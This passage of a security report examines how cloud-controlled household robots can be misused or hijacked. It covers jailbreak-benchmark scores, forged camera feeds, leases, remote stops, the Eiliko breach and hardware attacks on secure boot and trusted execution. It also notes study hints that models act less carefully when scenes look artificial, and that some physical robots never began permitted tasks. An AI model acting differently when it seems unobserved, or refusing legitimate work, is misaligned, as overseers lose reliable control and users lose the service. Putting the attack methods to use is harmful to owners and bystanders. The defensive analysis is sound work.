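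The low image rate is another problem. Utomo notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image a second. A person walking at a normal 1.4 metres a second covers more than the test's one metre in that time. Google DeepMind says on an earlier page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and it tells users in the ER 2 model card not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

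Alongside ER 2, Google released a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how safely an AI agent directs a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating rules;
- triggering a protective stop after a hardware fault or when a person comes too close;
- keeping impossible or unfamiliar tasks away from the VLA model;
- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

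Google's launch posts give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and, as Utomo points out, refer readers to a separate safety report. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, identifies a gap that even a good score would leave. The benchmark measures a model's behaviour under test conditions, but it doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Someone still has to decide whether the robot may enter a nursery there, for example, and record the decision where the server can use it.

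Google has published scores for ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a newer test made up of disguised unsafe requests. In the newest system, a general-purpose model called Gemini 4 Argon supervises the robot's decisions. Infobae reports that this model resisted 99.5% of the requests, compared with 82% for ER 2. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%, and says the test has 1,500 requests. Both sets of figures come from Google, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them.

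The small difference between Argon's two scores matters in practice. If each disguised request had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 139 attempts for an even chance of getting one through at 99.5%, and about 58 at 98.8%. At either of ER 2's scores, three or four attempts would be enough. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer. Running the model on a server instead of on the robot lets the maker count refused requests, suspend an account after the tenth, and correct the weakness for every robot at once.

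### False pictures

Even with better models, the server still depends on camera images that reach it through the on-board computer. Someone who controls that computer can send different images, such as yesterday's view of an empty kitchen, and can also falsify the robot's position, the weight in its hand and its report that it has finished a step.

Even crude interference with camera images can make a robot less safe. The start-up Robocurve tested whether robots would carry out dangerous instructions. In one test, a baby doll lay beside a baguette and the robot was told to stab whatever was not the bread. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, relaying the British outlet Metro, reports that the robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. A server can refuse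 to act on a blurred image, and probably should, but a sharp image of the wrong room is harder for it to reject.

Agentpedia's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 developer guide*, which covers Google's sample code for Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, lists timestamps and freshness checks for video frames. These catch a frozen camera or a slow connection, but not a forger whose computer also writes the timestamps. A camera with its own key could sign every image to prove that the image came from that camera, but it would also sign an image of a photograph held in front of the lens.

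The server could instruct the robot to turn its head and check that the view moves accordingly. The holder might then send images from a simulated kitchen, and *LEASH* gives some reason to worry about that. In its simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks that involved people. On a physical robot, those two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all failed to safely move a cleaver around a person's hand or hand someone a small knife. In many of the physical trials, the robot never began the movement. This is only a hint that a model is less careful when a scene looks artificial, because other differences between the two settings may explain the gap. The results also show that caution in real scenes can leave a robot unable to do the job.

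Checks on the server are therefore most useful against people who can talk to the robot or have stolen the owner's password, but have not altered the robot's computer. Someone who has altered it can let the server approve a harmless plan and then have the motors do something else, without needing to forge anything.

### When only the on-device model runs

A robot that runs only Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 does not have ER 2's safety functions. ER 2 works through Google's servers, so a robot without a connection can't use it to refuse a task or call a stop. On-Device 2 outputs only movements, as numbers, so it can't explain a refusal or ask a person what they meant.

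Google DeepMind's model card for On-Device 2 recommends pairing the model with an embodied-reasoning model such as ER 2, which would judge whether a task is safe in its context, and adding safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The safety tests named in the card measured collision rates, movement quality and how the model coped with unfamiliar situations. Google filtered the training data for safety, which may have made the model somewhat cautious, but the card does not claim that the model refuses dangerous instructions.

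A maker could replace the missing planner with a small one on the robot, but it would probably judge danger less well. *ARC* reports that smaller on-device models scored lower than large cloud models on ASIMOV-2.0, an earlier safety benchmark from Google DeepMind. No model tested on that benchmark reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body, so running the planner on a server would not solve that problem.

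The safer choice is to let a disconnected robot do less. It might fold laundry and carry cups but not touch the stove until the connection returns. A program on the robot would have to enforce these restrictions, along with any limit on how long the robot may work offline.

### Leases

A lease lets the robot operate for a limited time. While the robot is online, its computer regularly requests a new lease from the server, sending the robot's identity and a fresh random number. The server checks the account and returns a signed message with the same number and an expiry time. A program on the robot verifies the signature and compares the expiry time with a clock. Once the lease has expired, the program accepts no new tasks and brings the robot to a safe stop.

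The server needs to check which robot sent the request, whether its account is valid and, ideally, whether its software is genuine. A holder might falsify any of these. The random number prevents the holder from passing off an old reply as new. The clock needs protection too, because a holder who can keep setting it back can stop the lease from ever expiring.

The maker then has to choose the length of the lease. A short one stops honest customers whenever their Wi-Fi fails, and a long one gives a thief more time. Suppose that a maker has 100,000 robots and that each loses its connection once a month. Suppose also that the length of an outage follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so that most outages are short and a few are long. If the robots renew their leases continuously while connected, every outage begins with a full lease of length L, and

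P(outage outlasts the lease) = exp(−L / 1 hour).

Multiplying by 100,000 gives the number of stoppages a month:

| Lease length L | Chance that an outage outlasts it | Stoppages a month | Longest run after the last renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 84.6% | about 84,600 | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 36.8% | about 36,800 | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 1.8% | about 1,800 | 4 hours |
| 8 hours | 0.03% | about 34 | 8 hours |

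Under these assumptions, every extra 2.3 hours of lease cuts the number of stoppages by a factor of ten. The average customer's robot would stop almost every month with a ten-minute lease, but only about once in 250 years with an eight-hour lease.

Some real outages are likely to last much longer. A storm can bring down a line for days, and some people forget to pay their internet bill. If 1% of the outages came from a second group with a mean length of two days, an eight-hour lease would cause about 880 stoppages a month instead of 34. The maker would need a week-long lease to bring that back down to about 30. The right lease length depends mostly on these rare long outages, so a maker should measure them before choosing.

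How much the extra time reduces safety depends on the attacker. A thief wants a robot to keep or resell, and one that stops after a week is worth little more to them than one that stops after ten minutes. Somebody who wants to use the robot to hurt a person in the same room needs less than ten minutes. The time limit matters most for misuse that takes hours, such as a burglary or a day's work at a forbidden task. A maker could also set different limits for different functions, such as ten minutes for using the stove and a week for walking around the house. If the router broke, most customers would then lose the robot's cooking but not its other functions.

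An owner who has tampered with the robot may have no reason to disconnect it. The server then keeps renewing the lease until the maker discovers the tampering, so the owner can run the robot for the time to discovery plus L.

**A lease restricts a robot only if the cloud supplies something the robot needs, or if the local program that checks the lease is unaltered.** The expiry time is a number in a message, and it stops the motors only if a program acts on it. If the robot needs nothing from the cloud, an owner who can replace that program can run the robot for as long as its parts last, whether the lease was for ten minutes or eight hours.

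If the cloud supplies the plans, the server can enforce the lease itself by refusing to plan for a robot whose lease has run out. The owner can't get around this by altering the robot's software, but can by finding another planner. Whatever the server sends must also go out of date quickly. If it sends a key that unlocks the robot's AI model for a day, anyone who can read the robot's memory that day can keep both the key and the unlocked model. The cloud features in CloudEdgeVLA, a split system that combines remote features with local vision, go stale within seconds, so a saved copy would be of little use for a new task.

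### Revocation and remote stop

A lease works too slowly if the maker wants to stop a robot at once, for instance after discovering that an intruder is steering it. In that case, the server sends a signed stop command. The robot's computer verifies the signature, hands control to the stopping software and reports back when the robot has stopped.

Before the server can stop a robot, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, and the server has to identify the right robot. Knowing the robot's posture, load and surroundings would also help, since a humanoid carrying a pan of soup down a staircase should not stop in the same way as one in an empty hall. But reports of these conditions may be out of date or false, so it is safer for the server to send only the order to stop and let the robot's own software decide how. If an intruder has altered that software, the robot can report that it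 has stopped and keep walking.

A stop command also has to reach the robot. If the holder switches off the router, the robot never receives the command and keeps running, whereas a lease expires when no message arrives. A maker could try to combine the two by sending a permission every second and having the robot stop as soon as one is missing. This is a one-second lease, and under the earlier assumptions nearly all of the 100,000 monthly outages would stop a robot. Remote stop therefore works well against a malfunction or a remote intruder who also needs the connection, but poorly against a person in the same room as the robot.

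The maker can revoke a robot's access indefinitely by putting its identity on a blocklist, so that the servers stop sending it plans, leases and updates. This requires each robot to have its own device secret. If all the robots share a fleet secret, the maker can't block one without blocking the rest.

The maker also needs reliable records of who owns each robot. A seller could take a buyer's money and then report the robot stolen. A repairer who moves a computer board from one body to another can make an honest customer's robot look like a copy of a blocked one. Some of the company's staff must be able to reverse wrongful blocks, which makes them a target for fraud.

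If a maker blocks updates to a revoked robot and the holder finds a way to keep it running, the robot will no longer receive software fixes, including fixes to the software that keeps it from falling on someone. The maker might do better to refuse plans and leases but still offer safety updates, even to a robot it believes is stolen.

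## When the cloud service is breached, unreachable or closed

If a maker withholds plans, renews leases and sends stop commands from its servers, an intruder who takes over those servers gains the same powers over every robot at once, wherever the robots are. The servers can also become unreachable for an afternoon, or shut down permanently if the maker runs out of money.

### The Energize Lab breach

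In October 2026, a breach of this kind was reported in Eiliko toys, palm-sized talking companion robots made by the Chinese company Energize Lab. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* explains that the robots send speech to servers in Beijing, where Alibaba's language model Qwen writes a reply that is returned as synthetic speech. Sammy Azdoufal, a French security researcher, bought one that summer, examined its app and found that some of the servers never checked who was connecting. He described the flaws in a report on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and The Verge ran its own test with his help.

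Azdoufal could read the conversations and the profiles that Energize Lab's software compiled from them every night. The profiles recorded names, ages, addresses and family relationships, and almost 32,000 described children. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarises The Verge's investigation, mentions a profile of a 52-year-old woman that noted her isolation and her distrust of her family, details that a swindler could use. When Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide", he found passages in which users asked about death.

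Azdoufal could also change what the robots said. A reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the transcript within minutes. He then altered the robot's memory and the way its language model responded. The toy called the reporter by the wrong name, Martha, said that both parents had been killed in a car crash and argued that the Earth is flat. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it issued sexually explicit, coercive commands. According to Azdoufal, an attacker could do this to the whole fleet at once.

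Cybernews adds that he could replace the language model and the voice without the owner noticing. Replacing the model would also remove any caution that Qwen's developers had trained into it.

The Verge's investigation reports 13 million conversations, while Cybernews, drawing on Azdoufal's report, gives about 8.3 million. Neither TechSpot nor Cybernews explains the difference. Cybernews' figure covers readable text in one Alibaba database, so The Verge may have included other records or counted later. Energize Lab's internal data showed about 171,000 robots produced, 74,500 registered to an account and between 61,500 and 68,000 connected within the past year. The Verge's figure of 68,000 robots matches the top of that last range.

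Energize Lab was slow to react. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* reports that The Verge spent over a month writing to ten company addresses and got only a vague promise to tell the technical team and an automatic reply. Long after Azdoufal's 72-hour deadline, 42 of the 44 flaws he could check remotely were still open. Nine of the flaws received public identifiers on 15 October, the worst with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta*, Energize Lab has since apologised and says it has closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing replies and suspended the robots' long-term memory. The newspaper doesn't link to the statement, and nobody seems to have independently tested the repairs.

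In March 2026, before Azdoufal gained access, other attackers installed malicious software on a server that Energize Lab shared with two Pakistani organisations. Azdoufal judged that only one permission check kept them from replacing the robots' firmware (their built-in software), but he found no evidence that they had done so. Clubic says the robots also downloaded updates without verifying them, so a fake update would probably have worked.

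An Eiliko weighs about 230 grams and can do little except talk, but the imaginary household humanoid can lift 154 pounds. An intruder who could rewrite its planner's instructions could make it carry out harmful plans, even though every program on the robot would still be genuine.

### Robot vacuums and other fleets

Azdoufal had already found a similar weakness in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how to connect. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government site, attributes the access to a misconfigured server that accepted his credentials for about 7,000 active devices in 24 countries. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally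 creates vacuum robot army* notes that DJI's home battery stations showed up too, because they used the same messaging system.

Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a flaw in Shark's vacuums let a researcher known as tokay0 control the movement of one vacuum using a digital certificate he had extracted from another. He owned both vacuums. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

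| Fleet | What the researcher reached | Scale | Weakness in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiliko | Data and configuration: conversations, profiles, memory, voice, choice of language model | 61,500–68,000 active robots | Some servers required no login |
| DJI Romo | Data, including other robots' messages to the server | About 7,000 devices | One robot's credentials worked for others |
| Shark | Movement and data: remote control, camera, map, Wi-Fi password | Two robots tested; about 674,000 in one region gave a reply linked to the command feature | One robot's certificate could command others |

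Each Shark vacuum had its own certificate, as it should, but Shark's servers did not restrict which robots a certificate holder could command. A device secret therefore contains the damage from one opened robot only if the server also prevents that secret from being used to command other robots. Unitree made a related mistake with its G1 humanoid. Until the summer of 2026, its cloud service gave out robots' keys without checking who owned the robots, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*.

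Central control makes repairs easier. SharkNinja had fixed its flaw by 20 July 2026, and because it made the fix on its server, owners didn't have to install anything. But a database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, contains 255 records of flaws specific to robots, and only 127 have a confirmed fix. Of 1,134 assessed records, which also cover drones and AI software, 897 describe attacks over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe attacks that require touching the hardware. Physical attacks are probably less rare than these figures suggest, because researchers can look for network flaws more cheaply and have more reason to report them.

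Finding such flaws is also becoming easier. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) studied consumer robots, including a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner, in *Cybersecurity AI*, and argue that generative AI has removed much of the need for specialist knowledge. In solar power, the security firm Jakkaru broke into internet-connected inverters, which convert a solar panel's output for the grid. Its managing director estimated in pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) that the job would take about three days without AI and one hour with it.

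### Losing the connection in the middle of a task

A toy that loses its connection does no harm. Musio, a prototype talking robot that a Time reporter saw in a New York restaurant in 2015, fell silent without Wi-Fi but kept blinking. Energize Lab's older robot, Eilik, needs no connection for its games, dances and facial expressions, according to Gulf News' *Why desktop robots are learning to show personality*. It has no AI or voice interaction of its own. The add-on described in Energize Lab's *Eilik AI Station* supplies the conversation, so an owner who lost the AI service would still have the original toy.

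A household humanoid might be carrying boiling water when the Wi-Fi fails. If the robot freezes, it will stand in the hallway with a hot kettle until its battery runs down. If it continues with its plan, it may pour the water without the remote model that would have detected a child's hand beside the cup. A better response is to put the kettle on the nearest clear surface, step aside and wait.

The right response depends on whether the robot can safely stay as it is. A robot slicing bread should stop at once and put down the knife. One stirring a pan should turn off the burner before it stops, because the pan would otherwise keep heating. One helping an old man out of a chair must either finish the lift or lower him again, since stopping halfway would leave him hanging from its arms.

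A maker can plan for this by having the server approve a step only if the robot can end it without the server. Before the lift begins, the robot would need on-board software for both standing the man up and sitting him down, and sensors good enough for either. If the robot lacks them, the maker should leave that task to people, because no home connection is reliable enough to depend on halfway through a lift.

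Once the robot has reached a safe position, it can stay there or continue with reduced abilities. Staying put is simpler to test, but it lets anyone who can jam the Wi-Fi disable the robot, including a burglar who doesn't want it moving around and recording. Reduced operation keeps the robot useful, but the limits must be at least as strict as they are online. Otherwise an owner could loosen them by unplugging the router. When the connection returns, the server should request new images before resuming the task, because the child may have moved or somebody may have taken the kettle.

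Robots that can do simple chores offline also make a breach easier to handle. A maker that discovers an intruder on its servers may want to disconnect the whole fleet until it has repaired the servers, and customers would then lose only some convenience. If the robots can't work offline, disconnecting them would stop every one, so the maker will be tempted to delay and leave the compromised service running.

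### What happened to Moxie

Moxie, a companion robot for children, depended on the servers of its American maker, Embodied. In late 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. It told owners in its *Closing FAQs* that the service would probably end within days and that Moxie would then lose all its interactive and learning functions. Embodied offered no refunds, but it promised to try to prioritise buyers from the previous 30 days if somebody bought the company or its assets. It also supplied a letter to help parents explain the news to their children.

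The company had no legal duty to give notice, since its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time.

Moxie owners can run OpenMoxie, a free program, on a home computer in place of Embodied's servers. Members of Embodied's former technical team released it, although the company had said that its cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". Each robot first needed an update that allowed it to connect to a different server, and the conversation still relied on a language model from an outside provider.

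Replacing the language model was easier than getting the robot to accept a new server, which depended on an update from Embodied. Azdoufal's work on Eiliko shows that if a maker leaves the choice of server unprotected, a stranger can substitute another model without the owner's knowledge. Strong protection keeps strangers out, but it may also leave honest owners with a robot that no longer works when the company fails.

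Who runs a humanoid's server after its maker closes affects safety as well as convenience. If the maker's last update lets the robot accept any server, owners can keep using their $20,000 machines, but they can also choose a planner that refuses nothing. The limits the old server enforced then become optional, and only those on the robot itself remain. If another company buys the business, it gets control of the robots as well as the customers' data. Embodied warned in its FAQ that user data would pass to any buyer, who would decide how to use it.

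A maker that is still solvent could reduce these risks by depositing its server software and update keys with an independent custodian. The custodian could release them to an approved successor, or run a basic service that sends safety fixes and blocks stolen robots. Somebody would have to pay for this, and the custodian would become another target for intruders.

A household can also lose part of the service while the company is still in business. In *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*, Davis (2026) tested a $700 robot pet and praised its expressive on-device AI features, but concluded that locking features behind a subscription ruined the pet.

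### Who should be able to stop every robot

A remote stop can protect people from a malfunctioning or hijacked robot, but it also gives the maker power over every robot it has sold. A government that can give the maker orders shares that power, and could use it to disable a political opponent's robots or every robot in a rival country. Import controls address only part of this risk. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission put new humanoids, four-legged robots and their parts on an import blacklist, but a Unitree salesperson said the company already had licences for all its current models. A blacklist also doesn't restrain a domestic maker or its own government.

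One remedy is a stop command that can only halt the robot. The program that receives the command could only hand control to the stopping software, so someone who stole the stop key could not make the robot walk or grip anything. This removes the worst misuse, but halting many machines at once can still do harm. In the inverter case, Jakkaru found about 100,000 vulnerable devices online and a way to shut them down simultaneously, which could have disrupted the grid, according to pv magazine. The manufacturer, AP Systems, has since patched the flaw.

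Some humanoid robots would also fall, adding to the disruption. The stopping controller tested on a simulated Unitree G1 failed from 3.6% of its starting states. If a stop order reached 100,000 robots while 10,000 of them were moving in comparably difficult ways, about 360 would fail to stop safely, some of them near people or on stairs.

A halt-only command also restrains the maker only while the program that receives it stays the same. Whoever controls updates can replace that program with one that accepts other orders. The protections for stop commands therefore have to cover updates as well, where they matter more.

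Splitting the key makes it harder for one person or company to act alone. Suppose that five organisations each hold a share of the signing key and that any three can produce a valid order together. If an intruder had an independent 5% chance of obtaining each share, the chance of obtaining at least three would be

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

compared with 5% for a single key. The arrangement can also remain quick enough for emergencies. If each organisation had a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, three or more would answer in time in 99.1% of cases. Requiring all five would lower that to 59%.

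These figures hold only if the organisations are independent. A government with authority over three of them could get an order against all three as easily as against one, so the shares would have to be held in different countries. Ten minutes is also too long when a hijacked robot is advancing on somebody.

A maker could instead require several employees to approve each stop, which is cheaper and faster. But if the rule exists only in the server's software, an intruder who controls the server can skip it. With a split key, the robot rejects any order without a valid signature, even if the server has approved it.

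A sensible compromise would let the maker stop a few robots on its own but require outside signatures for a mass stop. The robots can't enforce this, because each one receives only its own order and the maker could sign 100,000 separate orders. The limit would have to be in the device that holds the maker's key. That device could be set to sign no more than, say, 20 orders an hour without the other organisations' signatures.

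Public logs instead expose misuse after it happens. The maker would have to enter each order in a log that anyone can read and nobody can secretly edit, and the robot would obey only orders that came with proof that they had been logged. Web browsers use similar logs to catch falsely issued website certificates. To protect privacy, an entry could contain a coded identifier that only the robot's owner recognises. A log can't prevent a wrongful stop, but it makes one hard to hide if independent monitors check that everyone sees the same log.

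**The simplest remedy may be to let a person beside the robot cancel a remote stop with a physical switch.** This weakens security only slightly, because a remote stop already works poorly against somebody in the same room. The remote stop would still halt a robot that a distant intruder was steering, and a government could no longer keep a robot halted against its owner's wishes. A thief could press the switch too, so the maker would have to rely on blocked accounts and expired leases to make theft unprofitable.

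But those blocks and leases give the maker a second way to stop the fleet, and none of these remedies prevents the maker from using it. The maker can disable a cloud-dependent robot without sending a signed order if it stops answering the robot's requests, as Embodied expected to do within days. A government could order a maker to do the same, and signature checks wouldn't help because the robot would have no message to check. Owners are protected only to the extent that their robots can work without the maker, and to that same extent the maker can no longer enforce its limits from the cloud.

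## Protecting the robot's own computer against modification

A robot that can work without its maker's servers has to enforce its own limits, and in most designs the on-board computer does this. Makers of phones, games consoles and payment terminals have long used built-in protections to try to keep control of devices they have already sold, and many robot processors come with the same protections. Each protection depends on the ones before it, starting with the first instruction the processor runs, so an early failure undermines all the later ones.

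### Root of trust and secure boot

The root of trust is the small piece of hardware and fixed code that every later check assumes is correct. In a typical processor, it is a short program built permanently into the chip, plus a fingerprint of the maker's public key, which the maker burns into one-time fuses at the factory. Software can't rewrite either.

The root of trust begins secure boot, a start-up process in which the computer runs each program only if its signature is valid. The maker first computes a hash of the program, a short number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one bit. It then signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the company. The robot's rule is:

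run program P only if the signature on hash(P) matches the maker's public key.

When the imaginary household robot starts, the fixed code checks a small loader, the loader checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the balancing program and the program that limits grip strength. If the owner has edited that limit, the hash no longer matches and the program doesn't start.

Secure boot needs no secret inside the robot. An owner who copies every byte of the machine gets only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. To run modified software, the owner therefore has to find a missing or faulty check, or make the processor skip one.

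Even expensive products can lack necessary checks. Android Authority's *New Qualcomm exploit chain brings bootloader unlocking freedom to Android flagships* describes a loader in Qualcomm's phone software that checked whether the next program was the right type but not whether it was genuine. Together with two other flaws, this let owners of Xiaomi 17 phones remove the lock that kept them from installing their own operating system. The other checks in the chain did not help once one stage accepted an unsigned program.

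The root of trust can be faulty too. Caliptra is an open-source root-of-trust design that chipmakers build into their processors. Models from the AI company Anthropic reviewed Caliptra's code and found a flaw in the update process that could have let the chip run unverified firmware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Modern Robotics reports that Caliptra's developers have patched it. Developers cannot patch a mistake in the permanent code of a chip that is already inside a robot.

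Secure boot leaves two gaps even when every check works. It examines programs only as they start, so it doesn't detect an intruder who later exploits a flaw in a genuine program, and a household robot may run for weeks between restarts. It also accepts old versions with known flaws, because their signatures are still valid. To keep owners from reinstalling them, the maker can have the robot burn another fuse at each important update and refuse any version older than the fuses indicate.

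### Keys, weights and protected memory

Unlike secure boot, encrypted storage depends on a secret inside the robot. The maker encrypts the AI model's weights and the keys on the storage chip, and the processor holds the key that decrypts them. In a careful design, that key becomes available only after the start-up checks pass. Someone who removes the storage chip and reads it on another computer gets meaningless data.

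Phones can strengthen this protection by mixing the owner's passcode into the key. A household robot usually has to restart on its own after its battery runs out, so it decrypts everything with nobody there to enter a passcode. A thief can therefore switch on a stolen robot and look for a way into a running machine whose data is already unlocked.

A passcode doesn't always protect the data on a device. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports Anthropic's claim that one of its models combined several Android flaws into an attack and tested it on a Pixel 9. The attack could have let someone extract photos from a stolen phone without unlocking it. Anthropic says Google has since addressed the problem.

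The weights are also difficult to protect because the processor must decrypt them to use them. A typical VLA model then occupies about ten gigabytes of working memory in readable form. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of the processor meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine, even if an intruder has full control of the operating system.

A small TEE can hold the robot's device secret and the program that checks its lease. But if the motor commands pass through ordinary software, an intruder who controls that software can keep sending them after the TEE reports that the lease has expired. To prevent this, the maker would have to route the motor commands through the TEE as well, which would add more code to it and make mistakes more likely.

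A TEE large enough for a whole VLA model has to use the memory chips outside the processor. The processor encrypts the data it writes to them and decrypts the data it reads back, so the TEE's security depends on how well it does this.

### Signed updates

Makers repair flaws through updates, but an update can also replace every program on the robot, so the robot should check an update's signature and version number before installing it. Encrypting the update hides its contents from competitors, but does not prove who wrote them if other people have the key.

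In February 2026, security researchers disclosed in AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) that update files from Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1 humanoid, relied on a hard-coded key. The entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD (2026), covers all the products Unitree was selling at the time and describes a weakness in both making and unpacking the files. It adds that nobody had published a way to install a malicious update without the owner's knowledge. That should reassure owners who worry about strangers tampering with their robots, but it doesn't protect the maker against owners who want to modify the software themselves.

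Some cheaper robots don't check signatures. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by IOActive, a security company that has tested robots since 2017, describes a window-cleaning robot that accepted any firmware sent to it. The firmware of a powered exoskeleton had only a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage but can be recalculated by anyone who changes the firmware.

A signature scheme can also weaken during the robot's lifetime. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies warned on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. However, a robot's permanent code may support only one kind of signature. If someone learned to forge that kind in the robot's eighth year, every robot of that model would accept the forger's software as genuine.

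The US National Security Agency recommends hash-based signatures for firmware, which should also withstand attacks by quantum computers. Each private key can sign only a limited number of times, and the signer must never reuse an internal state. The limit is high enough for a maker that issues a few dozen updates a year, but the maker has to choose the scheme before ordering the chips.

### Remote attestation

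Secure boot keeps altered software from starting, but the maker's server can't see whether it worked. Remote attestation lets the robot report this in a signed statement, which rests on a measurement m that protected hardware updates as each program starts:

new m = hash(old m, hash of the program).

The hardware allows no other change to m until the next restart. A program that starts late can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value, so the final m depends on every program that ran and on their order. The exchange with the server then has four steps:

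1. **Challenge.** The server sends the robot a fresh random number r.
2. **Measurement.** The protected hardware reads the current value of m.
3. **Signature.** The hardware signs r and m together with the robot's device secret. The robot returns the result with a certificate, issued at the factory, that links the secret to this particular robot.
4. **Decision.** The server checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that r is the number it just sent, and looks up m in its list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends a plan or renews the lease. If m belongs to an outdated version, it can offer an update instead.

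As with leases, the random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. A successful exchange shows that a computer with this device secret loaded approved programs when it started. If an intruder exploits one of those programs after startup, m does not change, so the exchange still succeeds.

The statement also doesn't cover the robot's body. Suppose the owner of the household robot tapes a photograph of an empty room over its camera, reprograms the elbow's motor controller to apply 50% more current than the computer requests, and replaces the padded fingertips with steel ones. The value of m stays the same, so the server still approves the robot. A maker could give the camera and motor controllers their own keys and include their responses in the statement. This would extend the check to electronic parts, but not to parts without a processor, such as springs and fingertips.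 The statement also doesn't prove that the computer that signed it is the one driving the motors.

All of this assumes the device secret stays inside the chip. Anyone who copies the secret can sign a false m on an ordinary laptop.

### What possession changes

Unlike a remote intruder, the owner of a robot can open it, attach instruments to its processor and restart it as often as necessary. This access weakens each link of the chain in a different way.

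Debug ports are the cheapest way into a robot's computer. Engineers use them to load the processor's first software and to find faults, and some give access to memory and can stop the processor mid-program. A maker can disable the ports with fuses before the robot leaves the factory. But repairers use them too, so some makers leave them open or protect them with a password, which may be the same on every robot.

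Attackers can defeat secure boot by inducing faults in the processor. A very brief disturbance of its voltage or clock, or a pulse of light or electromagnetic radiation, can make it miscalculate or skip an instruction. Every signature check ends in a decision to continue or stop, and a fault at that moment can turn a refusal into an approval. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded and each took five seconds, automatic equipment would need about 83 minutes on average. If the code made the decision twice and both faults had to succeed independently, the average would rise to about 58 days. Real faults are rarely independent, because one long disturbance may upset both checks.

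Chip designers can also keep a single wrong bit from moving the chip into a privileged state. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for checking chip designs, reported 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings in Caliptra, among them controller states that an induced fault might reach too easily. These figures come from a press release for the company's own product, so they justify a closer look but don't prove that anyone could break a finished chip.

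A processor's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it handles, which can leak the secrets that encryption and attestation depend on. A single measurement is mostly noise, but averaging N measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so ten thousand measurements cut it a hundredfold. An owner can collect that many in an afternoon by having the robot use its key repeatedly. Designers respond by mixing random values into the calculation or limiting how often the chip uses any one key.

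Less obvious channels can also leak data. In *A modern tale of blinkenlights*, Cauquil (2025) describes how he and a colleague used only cheap equipment to recover the complete firmware of a €12 smartwatch by reading it out through the watch's screen updates. A €12 watch has little protection, but the attack shows that an output rarely considered a security risk can reveal a device's software. A humanoid has dozens of motors, lights and speakers that might leak data in a similar way.

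Tamper sensors that erase the keys can make some of these attacks riskier for the attacker. They do less to protect the connection between the processor and its memory, because that connection is exposed on most boards.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs in servers through the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory chips. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The attacks exploited a compromise in how current server processors encrypt large memories. An early Intel TEE tracked the latest version of every block of data, so it could detect if someone put back an old one, but it could protect only a small amount of memory. Chipmakers gave up this tracking to protect much larger memories at an acceptable speed. The same data at the same address now always produces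 the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the key.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Data inside Intel SGX; attestation of AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key with which Intel SGX signs its attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys of Intel SGX and TDX; keys inside AMD SEV-SNP |

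The interposer in *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) behaved normally while the server started, to pass the processor's checks, and then redirected some memory accesses to locations the attackers controlled. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) passively recorded traffic on the bus and worked out the signing key from it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to DDR5, the current generation of server memory. With the stolen keys, the researchers could also undermine Nvidia's protected mode for AI processors, which relies on the main processor's attestation.

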